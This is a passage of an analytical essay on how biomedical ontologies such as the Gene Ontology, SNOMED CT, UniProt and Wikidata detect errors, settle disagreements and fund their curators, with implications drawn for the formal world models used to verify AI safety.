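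Once the curators had fixed the errors for a pair of terms and no gene still had annotations to both, they could make a rule that the two terms should not annotate the same gene. Rules can include exceptions. For example, a gene may have annotations to both *tRNA metabolic process* and *DNA recombination* if it also has one to *isotype switching*, a step in making antibodies. In a laboratory worm, the gene *prx-10* is exempt from one rule because two genes have fused there. When a new annotation breaks a rule, the database that supplied it either corrects the annotation or sends evidence for another exception.

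Wood and colleagues report 107 rules, 289 corrected manual annotations and more than 52,700 corrected automatic ones. Fixing 19 wrong links in the ontology produced over 45,000 of the automatic corrections. The curators made these corrections while preparing the rules, so the figures measure what curators can find by reading odd pairs carefully, not how well the finished rules perform.

A wrong annotation would not stand out if it involved two processes that share many genes for good reasons, such as transcription and chromatin organization. The method is also slow, since curators have to trace each suspicious pair to the original publication, but Wood and colleagues found that a rule takes little effort to maintain once it exists.

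### Errors in SNOMED CT that pass the reasoner

SNOMED CT does not use disjointness axioms. Without them, or some other way to express negation, no set of EL axioms can contradict itself, and no concept can be unsatisfiable. The reasoner still classifies the concepts, but it cannot flag any of the results as inconsistent.

In 2011, Alan Rector, Sam Brandt and Thomas Schneider examined the SNOMED CT hierarchies above a set of concepts that clinicians commonly use in patients' problem lists. They found that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, and did not classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischemic heart disease. They concluded that they could not use the hierarchies in their own applications without significant changes.

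Most of the faults were systematic, because the reasoner had correctly derived them from a few bad patterns. Rector and his colleagues could therefore diagnose them by changing a suspected cause, reclassifying, and checking whether the strange result had disappeared and whether anything else had changed. In many cases they could not have found the cause without the reasoner. But someone with medical knowledge first had to look at the hierarchy and notice that something was absurd.

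Anatomy caused particular trouble. An injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, but the amputation of a finger is not the amputation of a hand. To handle both, SNOMED CT traditionally used three concepts for each body part. For the hand, these were the entire hand, a part of the hand, and a "hand structure" that covers either. The finger comes under the parts of the hand. *Injury of hand* has to link to the hand structure, so that finger injuries fall under it, while *amputation of hand* has to link to the entire hand. If an author links *amputation of hand* to the hand structure by mistake, the reasoner classifies every finger amputation as a hand amputation and reports no error.

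*Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT* (Seyed, Rector and colleagues) compares this scheme with alternatives in logics of different expressiveness. The scheme adds two concepts for every body part and works only if the terminology's authors are very disciplined. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) had already found subclass links in the terminology that really meant "part of".

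A reasoner is even less able to detect a missing link. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how missing links affect searches of records from about seven million American patients. A search for a SNOMED CT concept also returns patients with any of its subtypes. The September 2023 US edition did not list *osteoarthritis of knee* as a subtype of *arthritis of knee*, so a search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients, about 7 percent of the 660,907 it would have found with the link.

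Wrong links make searches return patients who don't belong in the results. The same edition listed *finding of thought content*, which covers any observation about what a patient is thinking, as a kind of *disturbance in content of thought*. A search for the disturbance returned 212,681 patients, but without that link it would have returned only eight of them.

These are among the worst cases, and some of the other errors that Hao and colleagues examined barely changed the search results. Nobody knows how many such errors SNOMED CT contains. Researchers have written programs that suggest missing links, partly from the wording of concepts' names, and experts then judge a sample of the suggestions. One program produced 3,228 suggestions, and an expert confirmed 89 of the 100 sampled. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* describes another, which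 produced 982 suggestions, and an expert confirmed 118 of the 150 sampled. These figures measure how often the programs are right, not SNOMED CT's error rate, but they do suggest that the ontology lacks at least a few thousand links.

Editors do repair some missing links. Hao and colleagues gathered 812 links that experts had confirmed were missing in editions from 2015 to 2022, and found that 368 were in place by September 2023.

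Lee and colleagues took a closer look at a smaller set, all 58 concepts for computed tomography scans in SNOMED CT's Canadian extension. One of them, with over ten years of experience in this work, found at least one potential issue in 38 of the concepts (66 percent). That percentage would be a poor estimate for SNOMED CT as a whole, because the sample is small and comes from a single specialty in a national extension, and only one person did the first reading.

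The most common issue, found in 28 concepts, concerned whether an author had marked the concept as fully defined. If a concept has a complete definition but is still marked "primitive", the reasoner treats the conditions in the definition as necessary but not sufficient, so it will not use them to classify other concepts under that one. One concept with a different issue describes a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine with a contrast agent, but records the contrast agent for only one of the four regions. Neither fault produces a contradiction. SNOMED International also runs more than 200 automated checks before a release, but these mostly test whether the files conform to its technical rules.

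Editors' reasons for retiring concepts also show what logic checks miss. By Lee and colleagues' count, SNOMED CT had about 144,000 retired concepts with a recorded reason in December 2025. About half were duplicates (38,888) or ambiguous (32,800). A reasoner can spot a duplicate if both concepts have full definitions that match, but many concepts lack full definitions. It can't spot an ambiguous name because it doesn't use names.

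### Wikidata's warnings

Wikidata goes further than the Gene Ontology in treating rules as advice. Its volunteers attach constraints to properties, the relations that link an item to a value. One constraint might be that a person should have only one date of birth, and another that only a person or an animal can have one. If someone enters a second date, Wikidata still saves it. Logged-in editors see a warning beside the statement, and volunteers can later work through lists of violations and, as with Term Matrix, record exceptions.

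Blocking these edits would often be a mistake. Historians disagree about many birth dates, and Wikidata is meant to hold the competing dates. A constraint may also be too narrow for a case its author didn't foresee. But allowing the edits means that real errors remain until someone fixes them. Volunteers can also state that two classes are disjoint, but Wikidata doesn't run a reasoner before saving an edit, so an item can belong to both classes indefinitely. Anyone who reasons over a copy of the data has to handle the contradiction themselves.

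Warnings alone would be risky for a world model that supports safety guarantees, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that a system is safe. Maintainers could use Wikidata's approach for incoming claims, but they would have to resolve any conflicts before a verifier used those claims.

### Checked proofs and unchecked axioms

Proof checkers can now check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified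 the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dalrymple and colleagues therefore seem right that people need not read a proof to trust it.

Automated logic checks suit mathematics well because proofs in Lean normally rest on three standard axioms of logic, which mathematicians have had years to examine, and the rest is definition and deduction. SNOMED CT has at least one axiom for nearly every one of its 378,000 concepts, and most of these axioms are claims about medicine. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from them, but someone has to consult anatomy to find out whether, for example, foot arteries are in the abdomen.

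A model can be consistent and well supported by evidence and still be false. Biologists long thought that the Elongator complex, a group of proteins, modified histones, because laboratory assays seemed to show it. Wood and colleagues report that those assays were misleading and that the complex actually modifies transfer RNA. The old claim was consistent with the ontology, and published experiments supported it. A grid of shared genes might have shown that the combination was odd, but it took new experiments to determine which half was wrong.

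Some classification choices have no single correct answer. The Cell Ontology used to treat endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a kind of epithelial cell. Tan and colleagues call that position defensible, but most biologists keep the two apart, so the editors separated them. The reasoner then reclassified more than 40 cell types. Both versions were logically consistent. The edit would have changed the meaning of a safety specification that mentioned epithelial cells, even though every proof in the new version could still have been valid.

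ARIA's planned store would have these limits too. Refusing edits that lack a proof would keep out invalid deductions, which is useful when AI agents write most of the edits. But a proof checker checks only the derivations submitted to it. An ontology reasoner also derives consequences nobody asked about, which is how Rector and his colleagues found diabetes classified as a disease of the abdomen. A store that only checked submitted proofs could hold the same bad axioms for years without anyone seeing what they implied.

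ARIA will find it harder to offer that kind of classification. EL allows it because the language is so limited, whereas Ammann wants a language that covers discrete, continuous and random processes. For a language that rich, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of axioms contradicts itself. A search of the store could find some contradictions, but finding none would prove little. ARIA might do well to keep the plain classifications, such as which sequences encode which toxins, in a simpler language that a reasoner can process in full.

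Ammann's plan includes one check against the world: software would compare incoming observations with the model while a system is running and flag any that don't fit. This could expose a false axiom, but only after the system is in use, and only if someone is measuring the right thing. For example, a toxin missing from the model used to screen DNA orders might be discovered only after someone is poisoned.

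Maintainers can write some tests in advance. Rector and his colleagues recommended a permanent set of tests for SNOMED CT, covering every fault found so far, to run after each major set of changes and before each release. The witness classes in the Cell Ontology serve a similar purpose. For DNA screening, maintainers could keep a list of known toxins and check after every edit that the model still implies each one is harmful. This would catch an edit that deleted or misfiled a toxin, but would miss a toxin absent from both the list and the model.

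## How curators settle disagreements

When a reasoner reports that two axioms conflict, curators have to decide which one to keep. They argue about what a word should mean, what the evidence shows, and which group should maintain a subject. New experiments can settle only the arguments about evidence.

### What counts as an epithelial cell

The Cell Ontology's editors settled a dispute about meaning, not biological facts, when they stopped classifying endothelial cells as epithelial. A comment dated 2001 contains the argument that endothelial cells are not epithelial, and it is still attached to the term in the copy on AgroPortal, a website for browsing ontologies. The two kinds of cell develop from different layers of the embryo, and endothelial cells contain vimentin filaments where epithelial cells contain keratin. Someone could accept all of this and still disagree, because both kinds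 of cell form sheets that line a surface. Whether endothelial cells count as epithelial depends on which property the word "epithelial" is supposed to pick out.

The Cell Ontology came out in 2004, but its editors adopted the comment's view only later, to follow majority usage. Tan and colleagues also give a practical reason for the change. Under the old classification, the reasoner that now sorts epithelial cells would have included endothelial cells among them.

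Majority usage is a sensible test here because people share a vocabulary to understand one another. But when people in the minority search for epithelial cells, they now get fewer results than they expect. Someone writing a safety specification could avoid this problem by naming the property that matters, such as lining a surface, instead of using the contested word.

Editors can sometimes settle a disagreement without choosing a side. If two communities disagree only about a name, the ontology can list both names, and the OBO Foundry (2025) has approved a way to mark which name each community prefers. If they disagree about how to group things, a term can have several parents. Mondo's editors do this for diseases so that clinical, biological and genetic classifications can coexist. But this works only if everything the ontology states about each parent is also true of the term.

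### Agreeing on data before defining a cell type

Biologists increasingly identify cell types by measuring which genes are active in individual cells. Software groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate type. The clusters depend on the piece of tissue, whether the researchers measured whole cells or only nuclei, and the software settings. Two laboratories can therefore get different lists of types from the same organ even if neither made a mistake.

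The Cell Ontology's editors try to settle disagreements before they write a definition. As Tan and colleagues explain, the editors require community agreement on a reference dataset, usually through an official body such as the Human Cell Atlas. The cell type must also appear in an atlas that combines several sources, or in several independent atlases. Where possible, they look for other evidence too, such as the cell's shape or location. The definition then links to a fixed version of the dataset and lists marker genes, with scores for how well they distinguish the cell type. The editors treat any match between types as a hypothesis and publish the evidence for it. So far they have kept most of these definitions in a separate Provisional Cell Ontology, because many of the reference datasets are still changing.

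Names remain awkward. "L4 IT" neurons got their name partly from their position in layer 4 of the brain's cortex, but researchers have since used the name for cells with similar gene activity in regions that have no layer 4. The editors have tried adding "-like" to such names, but biologists don't use the resulting terms. The Cell Annotation Platform (celltype.info) gives researchers who label cells a field for recording disagreements with the Cell Ontology.

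Once people have agreed on a dataset, they have much less to argue about. But any flaw in the dataset affects every type defined from it. Maintainers of a world model could use the same approach for DNA screening by agreeing which toxicity tests count before anyone argues about a particular protein. This would be especially useful if some parties had money at stake in the answer.

### Conflicting evidence about an enzyme

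*Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how UniProt's curators handled a dispute over the enzyme SIRT5. An early study found that, in a test tube, SIRT5 removes acetyl groups (small chemical tags) from proteins. A later study found that in mice it activates CPS1, an enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood. The researchers concluded that SIRT5 did this by removing acetyl groups from CPS1. They hadn't shown that the removal caused the activation, but biologists accepted the claim for years.

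In late 2011, two research teams reported that SIRT5 readily removes two other tags, malonyl and succinyl groups. Studies of mice without SIRT5 then supported the new account, because succinyl groups built up on CPS1 while acetyl levels stayed the same.

UniProt's curators read papers from several groups together instead of adopting the latest one. They added the new activities to the SIRT5 entry and linked each statement to its source. They kept the old activity but noted that it may not occur in living organisms. In the entry for mouse CPS1, they added a "CAUTION" comment that SIRT5 does not remove acetyl groups from CPS1 in living organisms. They also attached the Gene Ontology's NOT qualifier to SIRT5's annotation for *protein deacetylation*. Curators use NOT when readers might expect a protein to have a function but the evidence is against it.

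The curators then wrote a rule that lets software annotate related proteins. The rule now covers more than 3,000 entries. A malaria parasite's version of the enzyme lacks the parts that hold malonyl and succinyl groups, so the rule assigns the two activities involving those groups only to proteins that have these parts.

Some researchers kept publishing the old claim. One group used an antibody that they acknowledged also reacts with some of the other tags. UniProt's curators first planned to leave that paper out, but decided to include it with a warning about the method. That seems right, since a reader who later found the paper might otherwise think the curators had missed it. The consortium took a similar approach to METTL14, another protein with a doubtful reported activity. Its later paper *UniProt* also describes plans to find and flag contradictions in existing entries.

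All this depended on someone having published the contrary evidence. Poux and colleagues write that errors are much harder to detect when no paper contradicts them. They suspect that some of the acetyl groups reported on other proteins are really malonyl or succinyl groups, but nobody can tell which without new experiments. A verifier that reasons from axioms also can't use a caution written in English. Of the warnings about SIRT5, it could most easily use the NOT qualifier, because that has a fixed meaning.

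### Who maintains a subject

The OBO Foundry tries to prevent disputes over ownership by having one ontology for each domain. *OBO EVALUATION CRITERIA*, a draft of its rules, says that rivalry between ontologies would defeat the purpose of setting a standard, and that ontologies are easier to combine when they don't overlap. Under the Foundry's scope principle, editors declare what their ontology covers and import other terms from the ontologies responsible for them.

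A group that wants the OBO Foundry to list its ontology applies on GitHub. Under the Foundry's membership requirements, software then checks the file, community members comment, and the Operations Committee approves the application, asks for changes or declines it. If the new ontology clearly overlaps with an existing one, the applicants must show that they have made a good-faith effort to work with its editors.

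Settling a disagreement can take a long time. An ontology of exercise medicine was already under review in October 2024 (OBO Foundry, 2024). Eight months later, reviewers were still telling its developers to import terms from existing ontologies of clinical measurements and human disease (OBO Foundry, 2025). The Foundry's committee had accepted it by October 2025. That same month, the committee was waiting for changes to an ontology of experimental measurements and treatments, because reviewers had found significant overlap with what the Foundry already had. By April 2026, the Foundry no longer listed that ontology as under review (OBO Foundry, 2026). Developers can still publish an ontology elsewhere if the committee refuses to list it.

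Some developers of overlapping ontologies have settled the overlap themselves. The OBO Foundry cites three ontologies, for cell lines, cell types and biomedical investigations, whose developers did this in a joint paper.

Other overlaps have lasted. *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?* (Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen, 2011) reports that, among six member ontologies, the Gene Ontology had 12 overlapping terms out of nearly 30,000. The frog anatomy ontology had 115 out of 791, and the zebrafish one had 113 out of 2,475, presumably because both animals have a heart and a liver. Developers had begun to reuse more of each other's terms, but so much overlap remained across the Foundry that Ghazvinian and colleagues thought eliminating it might be impossible.

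Some overlap between ontologies comes from mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies* found patterns suggesting that developers meant to reuse a term but represented it differently or incorrectly. In other cases, communities want their own versions. McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* that *hepatomegaly* in the ontology of human abnormalities means the same as *enlarged liver* in the mouse one. The Foundry also lists two broad disease ontologies, Mondo and the Human Disease Ontology. Mondo's editors coordinate 21 disease resources without replacing them, by combining their contents and keeping links to the originals.

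### The dispute over realism

The aim of one ontology per domain rests on a philosophical argument. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters, two leading advocates of "ontological realism", hold that the terms of a scientific ontology should refer to types of things that exist in reality, not to concepts in people's minds. Two groups describing the same part of reality should then, in principle, be able to agree on one description. In 2010 Smith and Ceusters defended the method against Gary Merrill's philosophical objections, replying that he had criticised views they did not hold and had found no errors in their work.

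In the same year, Phillip Lord and Robert Stevens tested realism in practice by comparing realist and non-realist models in several cases of describing biological experiments. They concluded that realism suits some topics but is too simple for others, where it leads to needlessly complicated ontologies. A missing organ can cause this kind of difficulty. Because an "absent spleen" is not a thing that exists, a strict realist avoids the term and records that a patient without a spleen stands in a special "lacks" relation to the type *spleen*.

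For a world model, Lord and Stevens have the better argument, because the model has to describe things that don't exist yet, such as a pathogen that someone might build. Realists can describe some of these indirectly, for instance as what existing materials have the potential to become. But the maintainers would have to agree on a convention for such descriptions before they could agree on the content.

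### One answer, ranked answers or separate contexts

The Gene Ontology's editors aim for a single agreed version. When they revised the terms for glycosylation, the attachment of sugar chains to proteins, they went through eight rounds of discussion and dealt with more than 18 related issues, according to the OBO Foundry. Some of the old definitions described sugars attaching at the amino acids arginine or tryptophan, for which the evidence was weak or came only from bacteria. The revision affected more than 100 experimental annotations. Users of the new release don't have to choose between classifications, but they have to wait for the agreed one, and it doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The arguments remain on GitHub as human-readable discussions that automated reasoning software can't use.

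Wikidata's volunteers can keep rival statements side by side. Suppose one chronicle gives a ruler's birth year as 1160 and another gives 1162. An editor can enter both years, each with its own reference and one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. The simplest queries return the preferred statements if there are any, and otherwise all the normal ones. They never return deprecated statements, which editors consider wrong but keep on the page, partly so that nobody unknowingly adds them again.

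A user who needs one birth year may therefore get two. If both have normal rank, the query returns both, and a program that takes the first is choosing arbitrarily. Ranks also do not measure confidence. Editors often mark a city's latest population figure as preferred because it is the most recent, although the older figures were correct for their dates. Anyone who can edit an item can also change its ranks, so the answer can change without any new evidence.

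Cyc's developers began with one body of assertions that they had to keep consistent. Around 1990 they started dividing it into "microtheories", each a set of assertions that share a context. In one microtheory there are no vampires, and in another, about fiction, Dracula is a vampire. A microtheory inherits the assertions of more general ones, so developers need to enter common knowledge only once. Two microtheories may contradict each other as long as no third one inherits from both. A query names a microtheory, and the software reasons only from the assertions visible there.

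This design would suit part of the SIRT5 dispute. One microtheory could describe what the enzyme does in a test tube and another what it does in living animals, and both could be correct. But the user has to know which one applies, and will miss anything relevant in the others. Choosing is hard because contexts can differ in many ways. In 1998 Douglas Lenat, Cyc's founder, listed 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail. Cyc's staff also had to decide which microtheory each assertion belonged in, which added to the already large job of writing the assertions. In AI oversight, whoever chose the context could often determine the answer, so a company should not be free to pick the context in which its own system passes.

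### How often curators agree

*An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) was the first study of agreement between Gene Ontology curators. It compared pairs of curators, drawn from a group of three, who annotated the same 30 papers independently of each other. The two curators in a pair chose exactly the same term 39 percent of the time, and one chose a more general or more specific version of the other's term 19 percent of the time. In the remaining 43 percent (the figures are rounded), one curator's term had neither kind of match in the other's list.

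Despite this disagreement, the curators judged 94 percent of the annotations correct when they reviewed the results together. They also found that a curator picked up 72 percent of the valid terms in a paper. Omissions alone could explain most of the disagreement. If two curators each find 72 percent of the valid terms independently, they will both find about 52 percent of the terms and together find about 92 percent. They will then share only about 56 percent of the terms on their combined list, even if neither adds a wrong term. The observed share, counting related terms, was 58 percent. The 94 percent may be too high, because the curators were judging their own work and could have missed errors they all shared.

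Many newer studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between curators varies greatly with the ontology. In *Annotation of biological samples data to standard ontologies with support from large language models* (2025), two annotators matched the same 50 labels to four ontologies. Kappa was 0.72 for the Cell Line Ontology but only 0.29 for the Cell Ontology, probably because the annotators chose different levels of detail. An exact-match score counts such choices as disagreement even if both terms are correct. *ECO-CollecTF* (2021) makes this objection to kappa for ontology work, though its own curators scored a respectable 0.69 when they annotated types of evidence.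 In *From literature to biodiversity data* (2025), two experts on insects and their relatives agreed less about which words in a paper named a species, a trait or a value. Their agreement was moderate at best and as low as about 0.35. When McLaughlin and colleagues gave three ontology curators and an AI agent the same requests, the curators differed from one another about as much as they differed from the agent.

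*Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase* (2022) has the most relevant result for a world model, because its curators predicted the effects of interventions. Three curators considered 100 disturbances to biological pathways, and all three agreed on 81. Average agreement between pairs was 87 percent, against 37 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.8. The two who knew the pathways best agreed on 97 percent. People evidently agree more when choosing among a few outcomes than among thousands of terms. But the two experienced curators had worked together on the material, so they may have shared some mistakes.

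### A verifier with two rival axioms

Suppose someone orders the DNA for a protein, and two curators disagree about whether the protein is safe. One writes an axiom that it is toxic to people, citing tests in animals, while the other cites tests on human cells and writes that it is harmless. The axioms contradict each other, so the verifier must use two world models. The specification allows at most a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm from any decision. The chances of harm below are invented for this example.

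| Decision | If the protein is toxic | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the order | 2% | 0.01% |
| Reject the order | 0% | 0.5% |

The customer wants the protein for a medicine, so if the protein is harmless, rejection will needlessly leave patients without treatment.

The verifier could pick one model, as a user of the Gene Ontology in effect does. If it picks the "harmless" model, it certifies approval and forbids rejection, and if it picks the "toxic" model, it does the reverse. Either way the answer is clear, but the certificate doesn't record the dispute.

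It could also average the models. If *w* is the probability that the protein is toxic, the chance of harm from approval is 0.02*w* + 0.0001(1 − *w*). This is within the limit only if *w* is below about 4.5 percent. Rejection passes only if *w* is at least 80 percent. Between those values, neither decision passes. Someone also has to supply *w*, and ontologies help little with that. Evidence codes and Wikidata's ranks are not probabilities, and neither is UniProt's note that an activity may not occur in living organisms.

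The third option is to require safety under both models. The curators then don't have to agree on *w*, and approval fails even if almost everyone thinks the protein is harmless. But rejection also fails, because it breaks the limit if the protein is harmless, so the verifier blocks every action, including doing nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow all three approaches, since their definition lets a guarantee rest on a single world model, a distribution over models or a set of them. Each model in a set gives its own probability of harm, and a cautious verifier uses the highest. A set works well for a dispute about evidence when nobody can defend a particular value of *w*. It makes little sense for a dispute about meaning, such as the one over epithelial cells, because the maintainers can give each sense its own term.

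Leaving harm from refusals out of the specification would prevent the deadlock, because rejection would always pass, but the system would then turn away useful orders whenever curators disagreed. Alternatively, the system could take the decision with the smaller worst case, which here is rejection, at 0.5 percent. The operator would then have a decision to carry out, but it would exceed the 0.1 percent limit, so the verifier could not certify it.

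Adding a model to the set can only remove permitted actions. Anyone able to add one could therefore block a competitor's system by disputing a single axiom. The maintainers would need rules for admitting a rival model and for dropping one when the evidence is against it. Publication alone would be too weak a test. It would have kept the old account of SIRT5 in the set, because researchers were still publishing that account after the evidence had turned against it.

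## Curator time and funding as the limit on growth

The Gene Ontology's editors needed eight rounds of discussion to settle one group of terms, and few people have the training to take part. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 100 to 200 full-time professional biocurators worldwide for the databases that draw on published experiments. One database may employ a large share of them, since Protein Spotlight's undated article *The art of biocuration* counts about 70 biocurators who work on Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt.

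Aleksander and colleagues report that Gene Ontology curators took new annotations from about 15,000 papers in three years, or about 5,000 a year. The whole collection draws on more than 185,000 papers since 1998, an average of nearly 7,000 a year, so output seems to have slowed. The same curators also have to recheck old annotations when terms change, as they did for the histone terms.

### Whether curators can keep up

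In *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases* (2007), William Baumgartner and colleagues borrowed a graph that software engineers use to judge whether a program is nearly finished. It plots the running totals of bugs found and bugs fixed, which should converge as the program nears completion. The researchers treated missing annotations as open bugs. From the trends in two databases, they concluded that curators would take far too long to finish annotating even the most important laboratory species, and would never finish all the known proteins.

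Ten years later, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, argued that curation was a much smaller job than it looked, because most papers contain nothing for a protein database to record. Two UniProt curators independently sorted 500 random articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and agreed on more than 99 percent of them. They judged 452 out of scope. Only 19 contained relevant information, and only 10 of those needed full curation, given what UniProt already held. UniProt's curators were fully curating 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year, and Poux and colleagues estimated that at most 2 to 3 percent of new papers, or 20,000 to 25,000 a year, were worth curating.

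That estimate relies heavily on ten papers. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from about 1 to 3.6 percent. PubMed was adding over a million papers a year, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 11,000 to 36,000. UniProt's curators were therefore covering somewhere between about a quarter and nearly all of them.

Poux and colleagues themselves estimate that UniProt covered only 35 to 45 percent of the relevant papers, but they say much of the apparent backlog is repetition. For the human protein spastin, for example, they found 77 papers that added nothing to the existing entry. They also say that a reasonable increase in funding would let them cover the vast majority of what remains. Their claim that curation is "scalable" therefore means that the job is a manageable size, not that the existing staff were doing all of it.

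Curators also have to find the few useful papers. For six months, five UniProt curators logged every paper they evaluated. Of 4,680 papers, 814 (17 percent) were new to UniProt and worth curating. Poux and colleagues estimate from this that the whole team evaluates 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year, though often the abstract is enough. The study left out proteins with thousands of papers because they would have skewed the results, but curators still have to deal with them. One such protein is Ki-67, which cancer researchers use as a marker of dividing cells and which appears in more than 22,000 papers.

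Recent figures confirm what Baumgartner and colleagues said about proteins. The unreviewed part of UniProt had about 253 million proteins in 2025, far more than people could ever curate one by one. According to Wood and colleagues, 1.2 million manually curated annotations in the Gene Ontology support over a billion inferred ones.

The number of relevant papers is limited, as Poux and colleagues said, but each paper now takes more work to curate. PomBase is the database for fission yeast, a single-celled fungus that biologists use to study cell division. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical small-scale paper on the yeast now covers three times as many genes as in 2000 and yields twice as many annotations.

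Poux and colleagues had pointed to PomBase as another database whose curators could keep pace, and they are only just doing so. Between November 2023 and December 2025, the number of curated papers rose by 364 and the number suitable for curation rose by 311, so the backlog fell by 53, to about 2,230. At that rate, clearing it would take nearly 90 years.

Wood and colleagues suggest that 3 to 6 percent of PubMed might be suitable for at least one database. They put this at 2 to 3 million papers, although 3 to 6 percent of the 37 million records they cite is only 1.1 to 2.2 million. If Swiss-Prot's 70 curators handle 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year, each handles about 130. At that rate, 200 curators would need more than 40 years to handle even 1.1 million papers. Curators have already covered some of these papers, but new ones keep appearing. Wood and colleagues call the job achievable with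 more capacity, which they hope AI tools will help provide. For now, curators also have to evaluate those tools, and many organisations expect productivity to fall at first.

### What curation costs

In *How much does curation cost?*, Karp (2016) calculated the cost of curating EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli* that his group maintains. Over five years, curation cost $2.1 million and the number of papers cited in the database rose by 9,606, which comes to $219 per paper. This figure excludes software, the website, quality assurance and outreach. Two of the curators worked in Mexico and Australia, which kept costs down, and he estimated that a team based entirely in the United States would have cost about $320 per paper.

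Karp compares this with open-access publication fees of $1,500 to $3,500. He also assumes that a typical research grant costs $250,000 a year and produces one paper, so curating that paper would add less than a tenth of a percent to the cost of the research. He was defending databases like his own against budget cuts, but his arithmetic is easy to check, and the excluded costs would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Curating 2.2 million papers at $320 each would cost about $700 million.

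But money alone would not produce the curators. Karp (2016) writes in a companion article, *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation*, that some biologists with doctorates can't become successful curators even after prolonged training. Curators have to learn naming conventions, evidence codes and complicated editing software, and keep stray remarks out of fields that software will read.

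Cost per paper is only a partial guide, because much of what a world model needs isn't in any paper. One example is common sense, which Cyc's staff encoded by hand. Douglas Lenat wrote in 1995 that they had written about a million axioms and that the project had taken a person-century of work, which works out to 10,000 axioms per person-year, or 40 every working day. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion.

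By these figures, Cyc's staff worked quickly and cheaply. But Lenat had planned a ten-year project, and four decades later nobody could say how many more assertions would be enough. PomBase's curators know how many papers they have left, and the maintainers of a model for DNA screening could at least list the known toxins. A model of everything a general-purpose AI system might affect would be much more like Cyc.

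### When the money is cut

Databases are cheap, but their funding is insecure. Oliver et al. (2016) responded to a proposal by institutes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to eliminate database funding over four years. This funding made up an estimated 0.37 percent of the biomedical research budget. Funders also suggested that databases merge or charge for subscriptions. Around the same time, according to Karp, the NIH cut EcoCyc's grant by 18 percent and the grant for its sister databases, MetaCyc and BioCyc, by 27 percent.

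In May 2025 the US government cancelled most of Harvard University's federal research grants, including one that supported FlyBase, the fruit-fly database. FlyBase then asked its users for donations. The loss came from a dispute between the government and the university, and FlyBase's curators had done nothing to cause it. The maintainers of an oversight model would face the same risk if they relied on a single host and a single government.

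PomBase's funding fell gradually, and it now has two curators and one developer. Its staff curated 822 papers in 2014, 289 in 2016, 171 in 2024 and 29 in 2025 up to mid-December. Carme and colleagues attribute the long decline directly to reduced funding. The curators have also been building causal models of the kind the Gene Ontology now uses, which probably contributed to the latest drop by leaving them less time to read papers. These models are about as close as biologists have come to a world model. By December 2025 the curators had modeled 115 pathways, covering more than a quarter of the yeast's proteins, and they hope to model the whole cell within three years. They began with metabolism, which biologists understand well, so the remaining pathways may take longer.

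A database with too few curators stays online, and a visitor may not notice that its entries are falling behind the research. A neglected world model could do more damage, because a verifier would keep issuing certificates based on it. The rules for certificates should therefore require evidence that someone is still maintaining the relevant part of the model.

A lack of benefit doesn't easily explain the cuts. Wood and colleagues cite a case study estimating that UniProt benefits its scientific users by €373 million to €565 million a year. In a survey of PomBase users, over 92 percent said losing the database would have a severe to extreme impact on their projects. But public funders pay for the data and users mostly get it free, so a funder can save money without bearing much of the loss.

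TAIR, the database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, survived the loss of its grant by selling subscriptions. An oversight model could do the same, but its obvious subscribers are the AI companies it is supposed to restrain, and a company could threaten to cancel if the maintainers added an inconvenient axiom. A compulsory levy would be safer because companies could not withdraw from it.

### Help from authors and volunteers

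Biologists have been trying to get unpaid help with curation since the 1990s. According to Karp, nearly every attempt that relied on the scientific community at large has failed. The Saccharomyces Genome Database, for baker's yeast, built a web tool for contributions after its users encouraged the idea, but received very few and withdrew the tool. EcoCyc's staff asked authors only to check existing entries about their own work, and soon gave up because so few replied. EcoliWiki's director promoted the site persistently at conferences, but its average fell from 46 contributors a year in 2007 to 2010 to 10 a year in 2013 to 2015. Gene Wiki, which created Wikipedia pages for human genes, did attract 6,830 editors, but they wrote ordinary prose, which a reasoner can't use.

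Databases have done better by asking authors about their own new papers. FlyBase emailed authors to ask which genes they had studied and what kinds of data they had reported. Over nine months, 44 percent replied, and Karp reports that the system saves two to three months of a curator's time each year.

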